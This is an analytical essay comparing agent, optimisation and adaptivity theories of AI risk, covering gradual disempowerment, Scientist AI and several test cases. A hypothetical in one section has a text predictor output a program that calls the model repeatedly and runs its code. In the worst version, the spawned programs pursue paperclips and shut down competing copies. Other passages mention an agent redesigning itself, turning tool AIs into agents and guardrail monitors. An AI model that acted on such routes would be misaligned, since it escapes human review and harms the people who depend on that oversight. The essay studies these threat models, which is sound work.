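People who have to work with today's concepts can compare the four positions by what they want a theory to do. They might want to predict a system's effects, find out whose preferences count, advise someone who has to choose, or design a system that stays within limits. A concept that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Prediction has caused the most argument, because some people think the danger from powerful AI comes from agents and others think it comes from optimisation.

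### A text predictor and some paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a forum post from 2022, makes the case for optimisation with a story about a language model that only predicts text. The model has no wants and no memory from one use to the next, and each use gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that would do three things:

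1. Ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, ask the model again for code that carries it out.
3. Run all of that code.

The owner reads the program and decides not to run it. It might only have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But in the worst version of the story, some of the new programs write further programs, which keep track of the time, store results in a database and shut down less organised copies. The collection then pursues paperclips as an agent would, although its only intelligent part is the text predictor, which is no cleverer than before.

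The post stresses that we can explain the program without supposing that the model had a hidden wish. The model was good at answering questions, it had learned that language models can write code, and a program like this is a good answer. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend using a different model. On this view, the danger comes from being very good at very general tasks, since good answers to broad questions include dangerous ones, and an agent only puts that ability to use. In the comments, the author adds that a dog is an agent but isn't especially dangerous, while a nuclear weapon is highly optimised for its purpose but isn't an agent.

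One commenter suggested a reason why strong optimisation should be dangerous in general. Human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow ranges, and pushing one part of the world to an extreme will probably disturb other parts. Suppose there are 20 such conditions, and a drastic change leaves each within its range with an independent probability of 90 per cent. The probability that all 20 stay in range is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

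But this treats the change as a random pick from everything that could happen. Engineers have built atomic clocks that would lose less than a second in a million years, and people can work next to them safely. When given a similar example, an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, the author replied that such tasks are safe because they leave so little room for unusual solutions. The claim is therefore about optimisation in broad domains, and it will stay vague until somebody can measure how broad a domain is.

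### Whether agency and optimisation power are independent

Another commenter summed up the post as saying that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", and the author accepted the summary. A critic objected that claims like this are clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, mainly because a system has to think while it carries out a plan as well as while it makes one. Someone sailing to an island, for example, can't plan every movement of the tiller in advance, because the wind will change.

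The author answered that the model in the story also produces each step only when prompted. Naming a good next step, given everything that has happened so far, is still different from taking it. The critic admitted not reading the post very carefully, but thought the objection still applied.

They seem to be right about different kinds of optimisation. A perfect sailing plan on paper is a tiny target among all possible plans, so it scores highly on Yudkowsky's measure without any agency. It is not an optimising system in Flint's sense, because a sheet of paper can't correct the boat's course when the wind changes. Correcting the course requires something that observes and acts, which is a large part of what we mean by an agent. Even on Yudkowsky's measure, "orthogonal" is too strong if it means that agency and optimisation power are unrelated. According to the post itself, strongly optimised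 systems will do their damage through agents, because agents are very effective tools.

Dovetail's researchers also consider optimisation potentially dangerous, but they single out agents because agents can plan generally. A thermostat can affect only the temperature, whereas an agent can aim at anything its world model can represent. If the model comes to include the agent itself, the agent can also aim to redesign itself, and it may conclude that it would achieve more as something closer to an ideal utility maximiser.

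They think only the world model limits what such an agent can optimise. That seems too strong, since a beginner at chess can picture any checkmate and still have no idea how to reach it. They also say it is very unclear how far the argument applies to systems that have only roughly the structure of an agent, which probably includes every real agent.

Dovetail's view would lead us to look for planning inside a system, while the post's would lead us to test how good the system's answers are across many tasks. In the paperclip story, someone who looked for an agent inside the text predictor would find nothing wrong.

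### Building intelligence without agency

People may be able to build capable systems that are not agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available observations, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the observations better. Its inference machine would then use those theories to estimate how probable a given answer to a question is.

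Bengio and colleagues say agency has three pillars, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its drive to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and intelligence is its ability to learn and reason. They claim a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and can only report probabilities.

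Their test for a goal is whether a system makes an arbitrary choice between an outcome and its opposite. Suppose that 20 out of 100 mushrooms that look alike are poisonous. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities will give each one a 20 per cent chance of being poisonous, because the evidence supports no other answer. If its designers count each poisonous mushroom twice, the best answer becomes 40/(40 + 80), or about 33 per cent. The double counting builds in a preference that the original program didn't have.

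Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its answers will get closer to the one correct probability. In the paperclip story, better answers bring more danger. These expectations are compatible, because "better" means more accurate estimates in the first case and more effective plans in the second. An accurate estimate that a plan would produce a million paperclips does no harm on its own. But a user who asks about 1,000 random plans and carries out the most promising one adds about 11 bits of optimisation to a system that had no goal.

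Someone could build an agent from Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, using a simple program to carry out the answers, and feeding back the results. The agent would be assembled in much the same way as the one in the paperclip story. Bengio and colleagues point out this problem themselves, and it is the main weakness of their proposal.

As a safeguard, they suggest that another copy of Scientist AI estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm, and block it if the risk is above a threshold. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the threshold, and by the paper's own definition these choices seem to give the combined system a goal. They also stress that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

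*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the broader objection that AI systems built only to answer questions tend to turn into agents. One likely reason is that people are slow to review every answer and act on it themselves, so a firm that lets its system act directly has a commercial advantage. A theory of agents would apply to Scientist AI only after somebody had turned it into an agent. To work out how likely that is, we need concepts that also cover tools.

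### Harm that nobody aims at

A theory that covers only agents also misses processes that get results without an agent. Suppose that one weed in a million in the farmer's field is immune to her weedkiller and passes its immunity on, and that the weedkiller kills 99 per cent of the others each year. If the survivors refill the field, the ratio of immune weeds to ordinary ones rises a hundredfold every year. After three years immune and ordinary weeds are equally common, because 100³ is a million. The weeds have no beliefs or options. Decision theory can help the farmer decide whether to alternate weedkillers, but she needs a theory of selection to work out what will happen if she doesn't.

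*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a much larger case, in which people lose control of their future although no AI system sets out to take it from them. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, workers' pay has made up around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Even dictators need people willing to staff their police and armies.

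If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will also have less reason to care about its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Suppose educating a group of children costs a government $10 million and later brings in $15 million in extra tax. If machines take over two-thirds of the work those children would have done, the extra tax falls to $5 million, and educating them no longer pays for itself. Nobody in this example wants the children to be ignorant, and every AI system may be doing what its owner asked.

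Kulveit and colleagues add that we can't rely on institutions to correct one another. If the state pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, for example, they come to depend on the state while it depends less on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or event. A researcher could therefore examine each AI system for bad goals, find none, and miss the problem.

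The broader concepts do better here. If a state tends to do whatever keeps it in existence, a theory of adaptivity can explain why it stops looking after its citizens once its survival no longer depends on them. A theory of optimisation can describe how competition selects for firms with low costs, whatever their managers want. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats firms and markets as nested optimisation processes, in which managers plan within a firm and competition eliminates firms whose plans are bad enough. The paperclip post treats evolution, individuals, companies and countries as layers of optimisation, and observes that none of these layers has nuclear annihilation as its goal, yet people got close to it by optimising for other things.

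In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out the people who would fight back. In his view, it treats technology as the driving force and includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so in its scenario society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because they will react to what they believe is coming.

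This is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they explain why it would be hard. The disagreement is mainly about how strong the opposing forces are. Suppose that each unit of influence that people lose causes a further loss of $g$ units through its effects on other institutions. If $g$ is below 1, the total loss is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

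If $g$ is 0.5, people lose two units in total. If opposition reduces $g$ to 0.2, they lose 1.25 units. If $g$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured anything like $g$, although Kulveit and colleagues propose some statistics that might help, such as AI's share of GDP.

A theory about institutions can show where the pressure on people comes from. But to predict how hard they will resist it, we have to know what they want, what they believe and whether they can work together, so the broader theory must also include agents.

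### Whose preferences count

Even the idea that people could be disempowered depends on agents. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. A theory that described only flows of money and power could predict people losing power, but it couldn't explain why that would be bad.

A theory of optimisation has trouble with preferences because it assigns a target to a whole system. For example, a compulsive gambler and a casino together form an optimising system in Flint's sense. The gambler may win for a while or stay at home with a cold, but from a wide range of starting points the system moves to a state in which his savings are gone. This prediction is useful, but it doesn't show that he wants to be poor. To find out what he wants, we have to consider him separately from the casino and ask what he believes about his chances. He may want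 to win money and overestimate the odds, or he may know the odds and enjoy the game. Both explanations fit his losses, but they call for different kinds of help.

A theory of adaptivity supplies a point of view, since some states are better for a living thing than others, whatever an observer prefers. But it may be the wrong point of view. A woman on hunger strike refuses to eat, even though her body needs food and is adapting to the lack of it. People who respect her decision give weight to a preference that viability doesn't explain.

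A theory of agents can easily represent a person's preference, but it works best when each agent has one consistent set of preferences. Many people don't, and neither do markets and committees that lack a utility function. It may be unclear what a company prefers when its shareholders, directors and staff want different things. Dividing the agent into parts, as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do, helps here because we can then ask where the goal comes from without assuming that the planner shares it.

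### Advising someone who has to choose

To advise someone, we need a list of options, beliefs about what would follow from each, and a way of comparing the results. Decision theory includes all three, so the farmer can use it to decide when to harvest. A bare description of a dynamical system shows where the system goes from each starting state, but starting states aren't options to choose between. For example, people who carry umbrellas come home with wetter shoes than people who don't, because they tend to go out on wetter days. Someone who only compared these histories might advise us to leave our umbrellas at home to keep our shoes dry.

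To give good advice, we have to ask what would happen if the same person chose differently on the same day. The five-and-ten problem shows that this question can be hard to answer within a theory of agents too, but it is at least a question about agents.

A theory of adaptivity suggests a different kind of advice, for people who don't know enough to assign probabilities. A gardener who moves to an unfamiliar country can plant ten crops in small plots, keep the ones that grow and replace the ones that fail. This method needs no forecast, but it can't help a patient who has to decide, once, whether to have a risky operation. A Cartesian frame can list the patient's options and the worlds they might lead to. Without probabilities or values, it shows only what she can ensure, which is of little use when the operation could either cure or kill her.

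### Keeping a system within limits

Engineers can often keep a system within limits without considering what anything wants. Suppose a reservoir overflows at 100 units. A flood brings in up to 12 units a day for at most five days, and the gates can release 8 units a day. The water can rise by at most 4 units a day, or 20 in all, so the reservoir won't overflow if it holds no more than 80 units when the flood begins. The calculation is the same whether a person or a float opens the gates. It uses concepts from optimisation and adaptivity, such as states, disturbances and limits, and gives a guarantee without probabilities.

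The guarantee doesn't cover someone trying to cause a flood. Suppose one of the dam's 1,000 sections is weak. A falling rock that is equally likely to strike any section has one chance in 1,000 of striking the weak one, but a saboteur who has read the engineers' report will choose it every time. Designers therefore have to think about agents even when the thing they design isn't an agent. This supports Dovetail's point about general planning, since a planner can look for any weakness it can represent. Bengio and colleagues likewise require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI system it guards.

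They also suggest making agents safer by restricting their actions, their knowledge or how far ahead they can plan. To do this, designers have to know which parts of a system plan and act, so they need some of the vocabulary of agents. Limits also leave some choices open. Farmers may want a fuller reservoir for the summer, while people who live below the dam may want the water kept lower for extra safety. The engineers' calculation allows any level up to 80 units, so choosing one requires a way to weigh the two groups' preferences.

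### The seven test cases under each theory

The table shows how each position would treat the seven test cases. The last column mostly uses the division of an agent into a goal, awareness, planning and the capacity to act.

| Case | Agents | Optimisation | Adaptivity | New basic concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Not an agent | An optimising system, but a dull one | Doesn't adapt | Has none of the parts |
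| Bottle cap | Not an agent | Not an optimising system on Flint's definition | Doesn't adapt | Has none of the parts |
| Thermostat | Borderline; an agent only with its designers on the causal test | An optimising system, together with the heater and the room | Keeps within limits, but for someone else and by a fixed rule | Senses and acts; people supply the goal and the planning |
| Natural selection | Not an agent in structure; perhaps one on the causal test | Roughly an optimising system while the environment is stable | The lineage changes but doesn't protect its own survival | Produces results without a goal or planning |
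| Ant colony | Unclear, because nobody has labelled its parts | A robust optimising system that is hard to retarget | A clear case | May need several models for different questions |
| Chess table | An agent by its play but not by its structure | A strong optimising system that is very hard to retarget | Doesn't adapt to new rules | Acts on planning that someone else did |
| Person | The central case, though people often break the axioms | Fits for single tasks but not for a whole life | Adapts, but has many goals unrelated to survival | Has all the parts, closely tied together |

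A theory of agents covers the fewest of these cases and supports the strongest conclusions. If a system satisfies the axioms and we know its beliefs and utility function, we can work out what it would choose in situations nobody has observed. People and markets often break the axioms, so these conclusions may hold only approximately for them, or not at all.

A theory of optimisation covers nearly all the cases but explains less about each. If we know that something is an optimising system, we can predict that it will reach its target despite certain disturbances, but not yet how it will get there or what it will do outside its basin of attraction. The stronger laws, such as the one for selection by random trial, hold only for particular kinds of optimisation.

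A theory of adaptivity would leave out the ball, the cap and the chess table, but it would often let us predict what a system will protect and when it will change its behaviour. These predictions are most reliable for living things that are close to their limits, and become less reliable the less a system's goals have to do with its survival.

Cartesian frames apply to anything we can write as a table of options, so their theorems are very general but don't show which tables describe real choices. Dividing the agent into parts works well for the thermostat and the chess table, but researchers have so far found few laws about how the parts behave when different systems supply them.
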